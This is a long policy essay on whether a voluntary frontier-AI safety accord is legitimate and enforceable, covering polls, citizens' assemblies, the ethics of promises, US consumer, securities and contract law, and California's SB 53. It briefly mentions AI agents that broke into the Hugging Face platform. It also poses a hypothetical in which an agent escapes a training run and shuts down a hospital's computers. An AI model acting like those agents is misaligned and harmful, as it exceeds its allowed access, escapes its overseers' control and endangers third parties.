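Democrats won both chambers of Congress in the midterm elections of 3 November, five weeks after the signing. The columnist in The Business Times reads the result as a mandate for stronger oversight of AI. So do some of the winners, according to *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026).

The most direct votes concerned data centres, the large buildings full of computers that run AI models. Mills (2026), in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*, reports that opponents of development won 40 of 41 local ballot contests. But Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) notes that 21 of the successful restrictions were in Ohio, and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. Data centres are also large and use a lot of electricity and water, so a voter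 can object to one nearby without having a view on how firmly a model should refuse to help with a cyberattack.

Survey results seem to conflict on how much AI mattered to voters. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster whom Mills quotes, said AI came last among the things that drove people's votes, at 1 per cent. But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters. Both can be true, because a voter who cares most about prices may still hold a data centre against a candidate. When Buchanan asked which industries Democrats should crack down on, people put AI companies alongside health insurers and drug makers.

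Two of the Accord's signatories tried to influence who would write the law. According to Miller and colleagues, Elon Musk spent about $224 million supporting Republicans in Texas, and Greg Brockman and his wife gave $50 million, mainly to Republican campaigns. Democrats won nearly all the statewide races in Texas. Texas voters didn't endorse Musk's preferences, but they didn't reject the Accord either, because it wasn't on the ballot.

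Elections mostly authorise people rather than policies. The new Congress will have the right to regulate frontier AI in January even if no voter had AI in mind, just as it will have the right to change passport fees. Democrats don't need to prove a mandate on AI to legislate, but their victory doesn't show that the public wants any particular bill. If they do nothing, the companies don't gain their authority.

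### What the polls asked

Pollsters have at least asked about AI safety directly. The most useful results come from Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) gives its margin of error as 3.5 percentage points. Austin cites a Wall Street Journal poll on regulation. *The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) describes a poll, published as a Semafor exclusive, for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a New York politician. The AI industry opposed Bores when he ran for Congress, so his organisation has an interest in the answers.

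Social Europe (2026) reports a survey of nine European countries, South Korea and the United States. People answered it long before the Accord, in spring 2024 according to the article's summary or in 2024 to 2025 according to its main text.

| Poll | Sample and dates | Subject of the question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll | 1,202 US adults, 24–27 September 2026 | Requiring companies to meet "independent safety standards, even if it slows down AI development" | 86% support, 9% oppose |
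| Quinnipiac University Poll | The same | Trust in "the leaders of AI companies" | 24% have a lot or some; 74% have not so much or none |
| Wall Street Journal | Austin gives neither | Immediate federal regulation; a pause in AI development and data centre construction | 57% in favour; 63% in favour |
| Semafor | 1,502 registered voters, September 2026 | The pace of AI; which of 13 issues matter | Half say AI is moving too fast; AI ranks last |
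| 11-country survey | 24,493 people, 2024 (or 2024–2025) | Creating an independent authority "to monitor and regulate generative AI" | Majorities everywhere, from about 60% in Italy and South Korea to over 80% in the UK |

Quinnipiac's 86 per cent is weak evidence of public support for the Accord's use of outside auditors. Quinnipiac asked about requiring companies to meet standards, which the Accord does not do, and it finished its interviews two days before the signing. Respondents also didn't have to say who should write the standards or how much delay they would tolerate. As Austin reports it, the Wall Street Journal figure on a pause covers both AI development and data centre construction, so it doesn't show how many people wanted to pause development alone.

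Small changes in wording can change poll results a lot. Quinnipiac also asked about the pace of development, and 77 per cent said companies should stop or slow down. About a week earlier, CBS News and YouGov had asked 2,051 adults a similar question, and 55 per cent said the same. Support for the current pace was 14 per cent in the Quinnipiac poll and 37 per cent in the CBS poll. Opinion probably didn't change that much in a week. Quinnipiac's options included stopping or slowing "until their safety can be evaluated", while the CBS options gave no reason or end date.

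Distrust of companies is more consistent. In a July survey of 1,690 adults, Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails* (2026) found that 43 per cent thought rules drafted by the industry mainly benefit the companies, while 9 per cent thought they mainly protect the public. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults that ended on 20 September, most wanted federal officials to play a major role in setting safety standards, according to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*.

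People can reasonably want those officials to have the job and still doubt that they will do it well. Fox News' *Too Fast, Too Unchecked?* (2026) reports that 63 per cent of registered voters in January lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI.

Even a perfect poll would not amount to consent, because consent is an act that gives someone else a permission they did not have before. A patient may tell a researcher that the operation her doctor recommends is a good idea, but the surgeon still can't operate until she agrees to it, and she can agree only for herself. The 1,202 people Quinnipiac polled had no authority to accept or refuse a risk for anyone else, and they knew that nothing would follow directly from their answers. *Citizens' Assemblies in AI Governance* (Frazier, 2026) says polling gives "only broad indicators" of how people might judge a proposal.

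Polls are still useful as evidence against a claim of consent. If a company says the public has silently accepted its judgement about risk, it has to explain why three-quarters of adults have little or no trust in the people making that judgement.

### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly is meant to produce a more considered answer than a poll. Organisers choose perhaps a hundred people by lot, adjusting the draw so the group resembles the population. The members hear experts who disagree, question them, discuss the matter over several weekends and vote on recommendations.

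Ireland's assembly on abortion shows how such a group can contribute to real consent by improving a proposal that voters then authorise. In 2017 its 99 members recommended ending the constitution's near-total ban. They could not change the constitution themselves, but a parliamentary committee considered their recommendations, parliament called a referendum, and about two-thirds of voters approved the change in May 2018.

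Landemore, Sorota and Tang (2023), in *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern*, argued for using assemblies of randomly chosen citizens on AI. Hélène Landemore is a political scientist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first digital minister. After Amodei called for a slower pace in September, the two proposed an assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments, in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026).

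Landemore and Tang's argument relies on a game called the stag hunt. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts, but any one of them could leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal. Every hunter prefers the stag and leaves only if he expects someone else to. Landemore and Tang think AI companies and governments are in this position. Each would prefer a shared slowdown to a race, but none trusts the others to slow down. To stay at their posts, the hunters need a way to check what each is doing and a witness they all believe. Evaluators hired by the companies and applying the companies' own risk limits won't convince a rival government.

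The argument depends on the game being a stag hunt, in which each player prefers to cooperate if the others do. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting even when sure that the others will cooperate, so assurance doesn't help. Trump told reporters in September that "whoever wins AI, wins". If he means it, he would rather have the lead than a shared slowdown, and a trustworthy witness would not change his mind. A global assembly would also need Chinese members, and it is hard to see how anyone could choose them by lot, or let them speak freely, without the Chinese government's cooperation.

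Tang has more practical evidence from Taiwan. In 2024, while Tang was minister, the digital ministry sent text messages to 200,000 random numbers about fraudulent online advertisements, many of which used deepfakes of celebrities. It chose about 450 of the people who replied, so that the group resembled the population. They discussed the problem online in groups of about ten and favoured making platforms verify advertisers and share liability for fraud. Parliament passed a law along those lines within months. The subject suited an assembly because ordinary people had seen the advertisements and hardly anyone defended them. People are less familiar with the question of what chance of catastrophe is acceptable, and they may remain divided on it.

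Critics also doubt that a temporary group can do the work of democracy. Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that scholars should concentrate on lasting publics and how they shape what people do together. An assembly disbands when it finishes, so if a developer ignores its recommendations two years later, nobody remains who can organise against the developer or vote it out. Carnegie Endowment (2026) notes that assemblies have usually had only tens or hundreds of members, and suggests that AI tools could help many more people take part.

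Public deliberation also takes time. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* describes an ideal process with deliberations in as many countries as possible, followed by a global assembly and local referendums, but acknowledges that "we may not have that much time". *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* offers a partial answer that seems well suited to a slow institution. An assembly could meet before an emergency to set limits on what officials may do in one, and could judge afterwards whether they acted legitimately.

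*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) would give citizens more influence over the companies through a council of 100 randomly chosen Americans, who would serve for two years after three months of training. The council would choose three "constitutions", documents that set out how a model should behave, from proposals by developers, researchers and members of the public who collect 100,000 signatures. A developer could ignore all three but would then lose access to federal contracts, which gives companies a real reason to comply. However, the council would decide only what values a model should have, so it couldn't decide that a model is too dangerous to train.

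### When the company asks the public

Two frontier developers have run experiments in public input. In 2023 Anthropic and a nonprofit, the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited about 1,000 Americans to help write a constitution for a version of Anthropic's Claude model. Participants voted on one another's proposed rules and could add their own, contributing more than 1,100 statements. Anthropic's researchers removed duplicates and irrelevant statements, turned the popular ones into principles, and trained a small model on the result. About half of the public's constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own. On the company's tests, the model showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's constitution and did about as well at language and mathematics.

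Anthropic called this experiment Collective Constitutional AI. It did not replace its own constitution for Claude with the public's, but it later added a principle about respect for disabled people that came from the experiment.

In the same year, OpenAI gave ten teams $100,000 each to test democratic ways of deciding how its models should behave. It said at the start that the results would not bind its decisions, at least for now. Both experiments gave the companies useful advice, but neither company asked participants whether it should build more powerful models or how much risk strangers should bear.

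| Exercise | Who chose the participants | Whether the result bound anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Irish assembly on abortion | A polling company, on the government's behalf | No, but the later referendum changed the constitution |
| Taiwanese assembly on fraudulent advertisements | The digital ministry, starting with random text messages | No, but parliament passed a law |
| Collective Constitutional AI | Anthropic and its nonprofit partner | No; Anthropic later adopted one principle |
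| OpenAI's grants | The ten teams that OpenAI selected | No |

In Ireland and Taiwan, elected legislators decided what to do with the result, and voters could hold them accountable if they ignored it. In the two company experiments, the company that asked for advice also decided whether to take it.

### The Buchanan and Keohane standard

The public can't be shown to have consented to the Accord, but consent may be too much to ask of a scheme whose effects cross borders. Allen Buchanan and Robert Keohane faced a similar difficulty in their 2006 essay on global institutions, because no world electorate can vote on the World Trade Organization. They wanted a standard that demanded less than global democracy but more than the agreement of governments. The Accord is much less substantial than the institutions they had in mind, so their standard should apply to it only loosely.

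They ask for the continuing consent of democratic states, since those states answer to their own citizens. One president supports the Accord, but no legislature and no other democracy does.

They also require "minimal moral acceptability", which means an institution must not persistently violate the most basic human rights. The Accord meets this requirement because it calls on companies to take more care and doesn't shield them from the courts if somebody is hurt.

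"Comparative benefit" is harder to judge. On this criterion, an institution loses its claim to legitimacy if people could have a clearly better one without excessive burden. The Accord is better than having no shared commitments, but worse than a law such as the EU's, which backs its duties with fines. Whether Americans could have such a law depends on whether the new Congress would pass it and whether Trump would veto it. The Accord could therefore meet this criterion in December and fail it by the following summer, even if its text stays the same.

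Buchanan and Keohane use "institutional integrity" to mean that an institution follows its own procedures and pursues the goals it claims to have. It is too early to say whether the signatories will do this. The first evidence will come with the deadlines at the end of December and January.

Buchanan and Keohane's last requirement is that outsiders be able to find out whether an institution meets the other criteria, and to challenge its goals and the way it answers for its conduct. They wanted journalists, campaigners and other independent groups to be able to interpret the information and press for changes, and did not think releasing a mass of documents was enough. The Accord does worst on this requirement, because companies needn't publish their audits and will write the standards at their own meetings. That also makes integrity and comparative benefit much harder to assess.

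The signatories could fix much of this without waiting for Congress by publishing the main audit findings and including critics in the meetings where the companies write standards. Critics could then show where a standard was too weak, but the companies would still decide whether to change it.

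## The difference between a moral obligation and a legal duty

The public never consented to the Accord, but the companies made the public a promise, and a promise can give people a claim even if they never asked for it. Trump seems to have meant something like this when he called the Accord "morally binding". He added that it "really is a form of protection" (Eastland, 2026, *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*).

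Critics thought the phrase "morally binding" revealed how weak the commitment was. Wired called the Accord a "pinky swear", a label that Austin repeats. Nautilus' *“Morally Binding” AI Safety Pledge Mocked* quotes the psychologist Gary Marcus, who thought the signatories were in effect telling the public "Trust us", and the law professor Kimberlee Weatherall, who called the document "deeply unimpressive". Safety advocates pointed out that "morally binding" does not mean enforceable, as The News International's *Can Trump's voluntary AI safety agreement be enforced?* (2026) reports.

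Anyone who makes the joke about the pinky swear concedes something to Trump. Children who link little fingers do make a promise, and it is wrong to break it, even though they can't take each other to court.

Outlook India's *Trump Says AI Deal Is ‘Morally Binding’, Urges Tech Giants To ‘Self-Police’* explains "morally binding" as a public commitment backed by political and reputational pressure. This pressure is a reason to expect a company to keep its word, but a moral obligation makes it wrong for the company to break it. Someone who promises a dying friend, with no witnesses, to look after her dog has a moral obligation to do it, even though no one is pressuring them.

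### What makes a promise binding

The philosopher Thomas Scanlon, in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), explains promises by the expectations they create. Suppose a woman is going away and wants to be sure her cat will be fed. Her neighbour knows this and reassures her by saying he will do it, and both understand what he is doing. Under Scanlon's "Principle F" (for fidelity), the neighbour must now feed the cat unless she releases him or he has some special justification. If he stays at home, he wrongs her even if the cat finds food elsewhere, because she wanted an assurance and he deliberately gave her one.

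The Accord fits much of this description. Its signatories wanted to win the public's trust and had good reason to think that people wanted reassurance.

The pact's wording is more of an obstacle. In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former official of CFIUS, the government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks, notes that the signatories "believe" each company "should" adopt the four layers of controls. He writes that any government lawyer would strike those two words from a CFIUS agreement because nobody could prove such a statement false. Saying that they believe companies should adopt the controls does not commit the signatories to adopting them. They used "will" only for their regular meetings.

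However, the signatories also made a vague promise when they wrote that "each of our companies are committed to doing this", as quoted in The Western Journal.

If a promise binds because of the expectations it creates, as Scanlon argues, a company that nobody believes would seem to owe less than an honest one, which is the wrong result. Other philosophers, including Joseph Raz, think a promise gives its recipient a right to the promised act, whatever the recipient expects. That seems the better view of a promise to a suspicious public. Even on Scanlon's view, the companies owe something to those who did believe them.

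A company could cheat without obviously breaking the promise, because the promise is vague. Suppose one of the six hires a respected auditing firm in December. The contract covers only the filters that stop chatbot users from getting help with weapons or hacking. It leaves out the agents the company runs during training and testing, although agents like these carried out the summer's break-ins and are the company's main risk. The auditor reports, truthfully, that the filters work. The company then announces on its website that an independent auditor has confirmed that its safety controls work as intended. In the spring, an agent escapes from a training run and shuts down a hospital's computers.

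The Accord does not rule out a contract like this, since it sets no single method of testing, as Kumari notes. The company could say that it promised an audit and got one. The English clergyman William Paley addressed this sort of excuse in *The Principles of Moral and Political Philosophy* (1785), using the story of a conqueror who promised a garrison that no blood would be shed if it surrendered, and then buried the soldiers alive. Paley's rule was that a promise binds in the sense in which the promisor believed the other side understood it. People who read that an outside auditor will assess a developer's controls understand that the auditor will look at the dangerous parts, and the company knows they do, so by Paley's rule it has broken its promise.

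### Whether a company can owe anything

Five chief executives and one company president signed the Accord on behalf of their companies. Some people doubt that a company can have a moral duty, since it has no conscience and cannot feel guilt. On this view, only the executives can have a moral duty to the public.

In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit argue that some groups hold judgements of their own. Pettit also developed the account of domination that supports public authority. Suppose three directors on a safety committee must decide whether to delay a model, and agree to do so only if it is dangerous and its safeguards are inadequate.

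| | Is the model dangerous? | Are the safeguards inadequate? | Delay it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Carla | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Most of the directors think the model is dangerous and most think the safeguards are inadequate, but most also vote against a delay. If the committee reports the majority view on each question, it contradicts itself. To give an auditor a coherent account, it has to overrule one of its majorities, for instance by delaying the model although two of the three directors oppose a delay. The committee can therefore hold a view that most of its members reject, and List and Pettit conclude that nobody can simply infer a group's judgements from those of its members.

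They think such a group is fit to be held responsible if it faces a choice that matters morally, can understand and judge the options, and controls which one it takes. The company with the narrow audit meets all three conditions. It chose what the auditor would examine, had its own records of what its agents had done, and could have signed a wider contract.

List and Pettit also have a practical reason for blaming companies. In the example, a lawyer might have narrowed the contract to save time, an engineer might have assumed that another team was checking the agents, and a publicist might have copied a summary without reading the report. Each mistake would be small and forgivable. If only individuals can be responsible, nobody is responsible for most of what happened to the hospital. Blaming the company doesn't excuse an executive who narrowed the audit on purpose, because both can be at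 fault.

A corporate duty also lasts longer than a personal one. Nvidia's promise would still bind the company if Jensen Huang, who signed it, were no longer chief executive.

### Who could release the companies

The person who receives a promise can normally release the promisor from it. So it matters whether the companies made their promise to the president, to one another or to the public.

If the six companies made their promise to Trump, he could informally release them from it. If they made it to one another, they could agree among themselves that none of them needs an auditor. *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model* (Sanger, 2026) quotes Trump as saying that the companies are "really going to be policing each other", which fits the second reading.

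The companies cannot reasonably treat the Accord as a private matter between seven signatories, because they asked the public to rely on their word. They appealed to the public's trust, Trump posted the Accord for everyone to read, and Zuckerberg told people it should give them more confidence. A defender of either view could say that the public merely benefits from the promise, like a boy whose mother has been promised that a man will drive him to school. The boy gets the lift, but his mother can cancel it. That comparison would fit better if the companies had given their assurances only to Trump or each other, but they gave them to the public too.

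If the public holds the claim, no one person can waive it, for the same reason that no one person could consent to the risk for everyone. Congress probably could waive it, for example by passing a law that replaced the Accord's commitments with different ones. Until then, the companies owe the public a duty that they cannot easily get out of and that the public has no obvious way to enforce.

### What a legal duty adds

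A legal duty gives someone the right to enforce it. If a landlord fails to repair a boiler, the tenant knows she can sue. In most American civil cases, the plaintiff must show that her claim is more likely than not to be true. If the tenant succeeds, the court can order the landlord to pay her or, sometimes, to make the repair, even if he still believes he did nothing wrong.

CFIUS works this way when it lets a risky investment go ahead on conditions. According to the former official, the law requires its agreements with companies to be effective, verifiable, monitorable and enforceable. The Accord by itself meets none of these requirements. Ben Buchanan, who helped write the 2023 voluntary pledge, told Sanger that the Biden administration knew such pledges "alone would not be enough" and so followed them with an executive order, which Trump later revoked.

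But a voluntary promise can gain legal force in other ways, even if whoever made it never intended that. The table applies five of them to the company that bought the narrow audit.

| Route | Who could sue | What they would have to prove | What they could win |
|---|---|---|---|
| FTC Act | The Federal Trade Commission | The company's claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers about something that mattered to them | An order to stop; fines mainly if the company breaks that order |
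| California consumer law | The state attorney general, or a customer who lost money | The claim was likely to deceive; a customer must also have relied on it | Refunds and an order to stop; fines for the state |
| Securities fraud | Investors, or the Securities and Exchange Commission | A material falsehood, told knowingly or recklessly; investors must also prove reliance and a resulting loss | Damages for investors; fines for the government |
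| Contract | Whoever has an agreement that includes the promise | A binding agreement, a breach and a loss | Damages, or occasionally an order to perform |
| California's SB 53 | The state attorney general | The company broke its published safety framework, or lied about it or about catastrophic risk | Up to $1 million per violation |

### The Federal Trade Commission

Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), believes that the agency could enforce the Accord. Zweifel-Keegan, in *A view from DC*, a column for an association of privacy professionals, agrees. Their argument doesn't depend on the Accord being a law, because the FTC Act already forbids companies to deceive consumers. Mondaq's *The FTC’s Proposed Policy Statement Concerning The Suppression Of Accuracy* (2026) explains that the FTC considers a statement, omission or practice deceptive if it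 is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably and is material to her decision. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

The messaging company Snapchat voluntarily promised that users' photos would disappear. Recipients could easily save them, so the FTC charged the company with deception in 2014.

The company in the example is in a similar position. A manager at a small clinic who reads that an auditor has confirmed the company's "safety controls" would reasonably assume that the auditor had looked at the agents. If she chose the model partly for that reason, the omission was material, and the FTC has long treated small businesses as consumers. The case would be much weaker if the company had announced only that an auditor had checked its chatbot filters. It would be weaker still if the company had announced nothing, because the FTC would then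 have to rely on the Accord itself, which uses the words "believe" and "should".

The usual reply to Chilson is that winning such a case achieves little. Snapchat paid no fine, but agreed not to mislead users again and accepted 20 years of outside monitoring. In 2021 the Supreme Court weakened the remedy by ruling unanimously that the FTC could not use its main route to the federal courts to recover consumers' money. The FTC can still get refunds in some cases of dishonesty, but only after a longer process.

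Violating an FTC order can cost a company far more than the conduct that led to the order. Facebook paid nothing when it settled FTC charges over broken privacy promises in 2011, but it paid $5 billion in 2019 for violating that settlement. Likewise, a developer might not face a large penalty for a misleading claim about an audit until it made a second one, in violation of an order over the first.

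That threat depends on the order staying in force. In December 2025 the FTC set aside its order against Rytr, a company whose AI tool could write fake customer reviews, partly because the order burdened innovation, according to Skadden's *The FTC Enters New Chapter In Its Approach To Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Holland & Knight's *A Look At The FTC's Current Approach To AI Regulation* adds that the administration's AI Action Plan told the agency to review all its final orders for such burdens. Both law firms find that the FTC still pursues companies that lie about what their AI can do. A misleading claim about an audit is the kind of conduct the agency still pursues, because it is the company's own statement, whereas the Rytr order concerned what customers might do with a tool.

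The FTC investigation that became public just after the signing concerns risks to consumers. When *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (Keith, 2026) was published, the agency had not said whether it had found any violation. The inquiry began before OpenAI disclosed in July that its agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, so it was not an attempt to enforce the Accord. According to NDTV Profit's *US FTC Launches Sweeping Probe Into OpenAI, Anthropic, Other AI Labs*, the FTC was expected to seek testimony from executives.

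*FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) reports that the inquiry also covers METR, a research group that tests frontier models. An auditor that endorsed a misleading claim might also have to answer to the FTC. But few outsiders can do this work, and an investigation could make even careful ones reluctant to do it.

Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has said that "audit trails tell the real story", and he rejects the idea that a company can blame its agents for what they do. In the example, the company's records would show that it knew about its agents and kept them out of the audit. Ferguson might still choose not to bring a case. Austin quotes an official at the agency who told the New York Post that "We need to win this SI race absolutely". A legal duty is close to voluntary in practice if the only party who can enforce it would rather not.

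### State consumer law

California can act without the FTC because its consumer laws also forbid misleading business claims. A case against Nike shows how broadly those laws can apply. In the 1990s Nike defended itself against reports of bad conditions in its suppliers' factories, partly in letters to newspapers and universities. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued it for misleading the public. Nike argued that the Constitution protected its statements as part of a political debate. In 2002 the California Supreme Court ruled four to three that they were commercial speech, because a company was describing its own operations to people who might buy its shoes. Nike later settled for $1.5 million, which went to a group that monitors factories.

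A developer's statement about its own safety controls looks like the same kind of speech. But Kasky could not bring his case today, because in 2004 California voters limited private suits under this law to plaintiffs who have lost money or property. The clinic might recover part of what it paid for the model, but its patients, who bought nothing from the company, would have no claim.

The attorney general does not need to have lost anything, and can seek up to $2,500 for each violation. Courts can count each misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants. A company that repeated a false audit claim to millions of customers would risk large penalties.

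### Securities law

Investors have a stronger financial motive to sue than most customers. But courts dismiss many of their claims because the company's statement was "puffery", optimism so vague that no sensible investor would rely on it. In 2019 a federal appeals court rejected a suit against the health insurer Cigna over statements about its commitment to integrity and compliance, and called one of them "a textbook example" of puffery. A suit over the Accord's phrase "robust internal controls" would probably fail for the same reason.

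Courts can treat specific claims differently. Massey Energy, a coal company, had published figures that made its mines look unusually safe. In 2010 an explosion at one of them killed 29 miners. Massey's shareholders sued, a judge refused to dismiss the case, and the company's new owner settled for $265 million. A developer's claim that an independent auditor has confirmed its controls is closer to Massey's figures than to Cigna's statements about its integrity, because the confirmation either happened or did not.

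The words "we believe" protect a company less than the former CFIUS official suggests. In 2015 the Supreme Court held that an investor can sue over an opinion the company sincerely held if the company left out facts about the basis for that opinion and so misled a reasonable reader. A developer may have left out such a fact if it says it "believes" its controls are sound but doesn't disclose that the audit it relied on skipped the main risk.

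Investors would still need to show that somebody at the company knew the claim was misleading or was reckless about it. They would also need to show that they lost money because the truth came out, for example when reporters found the audit contract and the share price fell. People who buy shares in a company's initial public offering can sue over a false statement in the offering documents without proving intent. This rule is relevant to Anthropic, whose leaked prospectus, according to Basu, warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". Such warnings help a company in court only if they are honest. In 2021 an appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent company, Alphabet, for describing a security risk as hypothetical after its staff had found a real flaw.

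These cases compensate shareholders. If the hospital's patients die and the share price doesn't move, securities law has little to offer anyone.

### Contract

American courts usually enforce a promise, even a signed one, only if each side gives something in return. Trump gave the companies nothing in the text of the Accord. He did not agree to hold off on regulation, though the companies might have hoped he would.

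Courts sometimes make an exception for a person who reasonably relied on a promise and was harmed as a result. Cecilia Barnes's former boyfriend had posted fake profiles of her on Yahoo with nude photographs, and she said a Yahoo executive had told her by phone that the company would take care of it. In 2009 a federal appeals court allowed her to pursue a claim based on that promise. But the executive had spoken to Barnes about her own problem, while the hospital in the example would have to show that it relied on a statement made to the public and that the statement was definite enough to enforce.

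Contract works better when a customer writes the promise into the purchase agreement. The clinic, or a federal agency with more bargaining power, could refuse to buy a model unless the seller guaranteed that an independent auditor had examined every system that runs agents. A seller that had commissioned only the narrow audit would then clearly be in breach. Buyers could do the same with other voluntary pledges. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse) describes one set, the ten Dumfries House Principles, which Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and others agreed to in Britain in December.

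### California's SB 53

Governor Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, exactly a year before the Accord. Its strictest rules apply to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must publish and follow a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. The law defines these as risks that a model will contribute to a single incident causing more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, by means such as a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight.

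The law leaves most of a framework's content to the developer. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks and its safeguards against them, but the developer decides how much those third parties examine. A developer whose outside auditors don't check the agents it uses internally violates the law if its framework states that they will, but complies if the framework honestly describes the narrower audit.

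SB 53 separately forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether a developer is following its framework. The company's claim about its audit might be such a statement, although the company could argue in its defence that the claim was reasonable and made in good faith.

The maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than a millionth of the $1.4 trillion valuation OpenAI was reportedly seeking. A fine that small is unlikely to change what a frontier developer does if a delay would cost more. The law's protection for employees may be more useful. An engineer who knows why the agents were missing from the audit can report a serious danger to the attorney general and sue if the company punishes her for reporting it.

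The hospital has gained very little from these laws. Federal hacking law may not help it either. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, told senators in the autumn that the main statute requires somebody to "intentionally access" a computer, and nobody at the company meant its agent to break in. The hospital's best case is probably for negligence, with the narrow audit as evidence that the company was careless. A legal nonprofit in California has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack, Nautilus reports. But the hospital could bring a negligence claim even if the company had never signed the Accord. Most laws that make a promise enforceable protect people who bought something because of it, but the companies made this promise to everyone.

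### A promise that the promisor can rewrite

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. It committed the company to pause training or delay releasing new models whenever the models' abilities outpaced its safety measures. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

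Anthropic gave its reasons in the new policy and the accompanying announcement. It argued that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace and the world could become less safe. The careful developer would also lose its ability to do safety research on the newest models. Anthropic added that a single company might be unable to achieve the strongest safeguards without help from governments, and that governments had been slow to act. It said it could have defined those safeguards to be easy to meet, but that this would have defeated the purpose of the policy. So it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do. It also promised regular reports on the risks of its models.

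These are serious reasons, and publishing them was more honest than quietly lowering the standard. Whether they excuse the change depends on what Anthropic promised in 2023. Thomas Hobbes wrote in *Leviathan* (1651) that "he that is bound to himself only, is not bound", because he can release himself whenever he likes. A critic could say this about every safety framework that a company can amend.

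Anthropic can answer that it never hid its power to amend the policy, so anyone who read it carefully knew the pledge might change. Under the 2023 version, the board would approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the company's public mission. That version also allowed Anthropic to loosen the policy in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless rival threatening global catastrophe.

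Under American contract law, if a company can drop its side of a bargain at any moment, courts may call its promise "illusory" and refuse to enforce the bargain. But if the company must give notice first and cannot apply the change retroactively, courts often treat the promise as binding until the notice period ends. By analogy, Anthropic's original pledge barred it from secretly training a model that the policy required it to pause, but allowed it to change the policy openly and then train the model.

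Scanlon's weaker "Principle L", for loss prevention, fits this kind of commitment. Under it, someone who has led others to expect something must take reasonable steps to prevent them from suffering a loss as a result, and a timely warning can be enough. Principle F, which covers full promises, requires their consent. If the pause pledge was a statement of current policy, Anthropic needed only to warn people. If it was a promise to the public, Anthropic needed the public's consent, and neither a warning nor its own judgement that the public would be better off without the pledge was enough.

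The first reading fits the amendment clause, but many people understood the pledge in the second way. A company that gains trust and recruits staff by pledging to pause can't fairly tell those people later that they should have read the section on updates. Even on the weaker reading, Anthropic gave poor warning, because it announced the change on the day it took effect. Employees who had joined because of the pledge, and legislators who were reassured by it, had no time to object. Several months' notice and a public reply to the main objections before the change would have been fairer.

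SB 53 does not close this gap. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it needs no one's approval. Anthropic also wrote a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept the Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. That is legal and makes some sense, since a company that could be fined for missing its most ambitious goals might stop publishing them. But it also lets a company keep its boldest promises out of the document that can be enforced.

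The Accord has no amendment process, so a signatory that wanted to leave would have to publicly break its commitment. Negotiating a narrower audit contract would be much less embarrassing, and few people outside the company would know as long as nobody has to publish those contracts.

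## Whether commitments hold when nobody can enforce them

A developer that paid for an audit of its chatbot filters but not its agents would face little legal risk. It might still pay for the wider audit, because customers, employees or investors could find out what the narrow one left out and punish the company for it. Defenders of self-regulation rely on this kind of pressure, and many companies do keep promises because of it, without being taken to court.

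### When it pays to keep a promise

A company that cares only about money will keep a promise when the cost of complying (C) is less than the chance of detection (p) times the loss if caught (L), or C < p × L. This assumes that breaking the promise costs nothing if nobody finds out. The economist Gary Becker built a theory of crime on the same comparison in 1968.

Suppose, with invented figures, that it costs an extra $40 million to have an auditor examine the agents as well as the filters. If the company skips the agents and the public finds out, it will lose $500 million from cancelled contracts and resignations. If the chance of the public finding out is 10 per cent, the expected loss is $50 million, so the company is better off buying the wider audit.

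Competition raises the cost of complying. If the wider audit delays a release by three weeks, and a rival uses the time to sign customers worth $60 million, the audit's total cost rises from $40 million to $100 million and the company will skip it. Secrecy lowers the chance of detection, perhaps to 5 per cent if only a few people ever see the audit contract. The expected loss from skipping the audit would then be $25 million, which is less than even the original $40 million cost.

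| Situation (all figures invented) | Cost of the wider audit | Chance of detection | Expected loss from skipping it | Does the wider audit pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival, some leaks | $40m | 10% | $50m | Yes |
| Close rival, some leaks | $100m | 10% | $50m | No |
| No close rival, secret contract | $40m | 5% | $25m | No |
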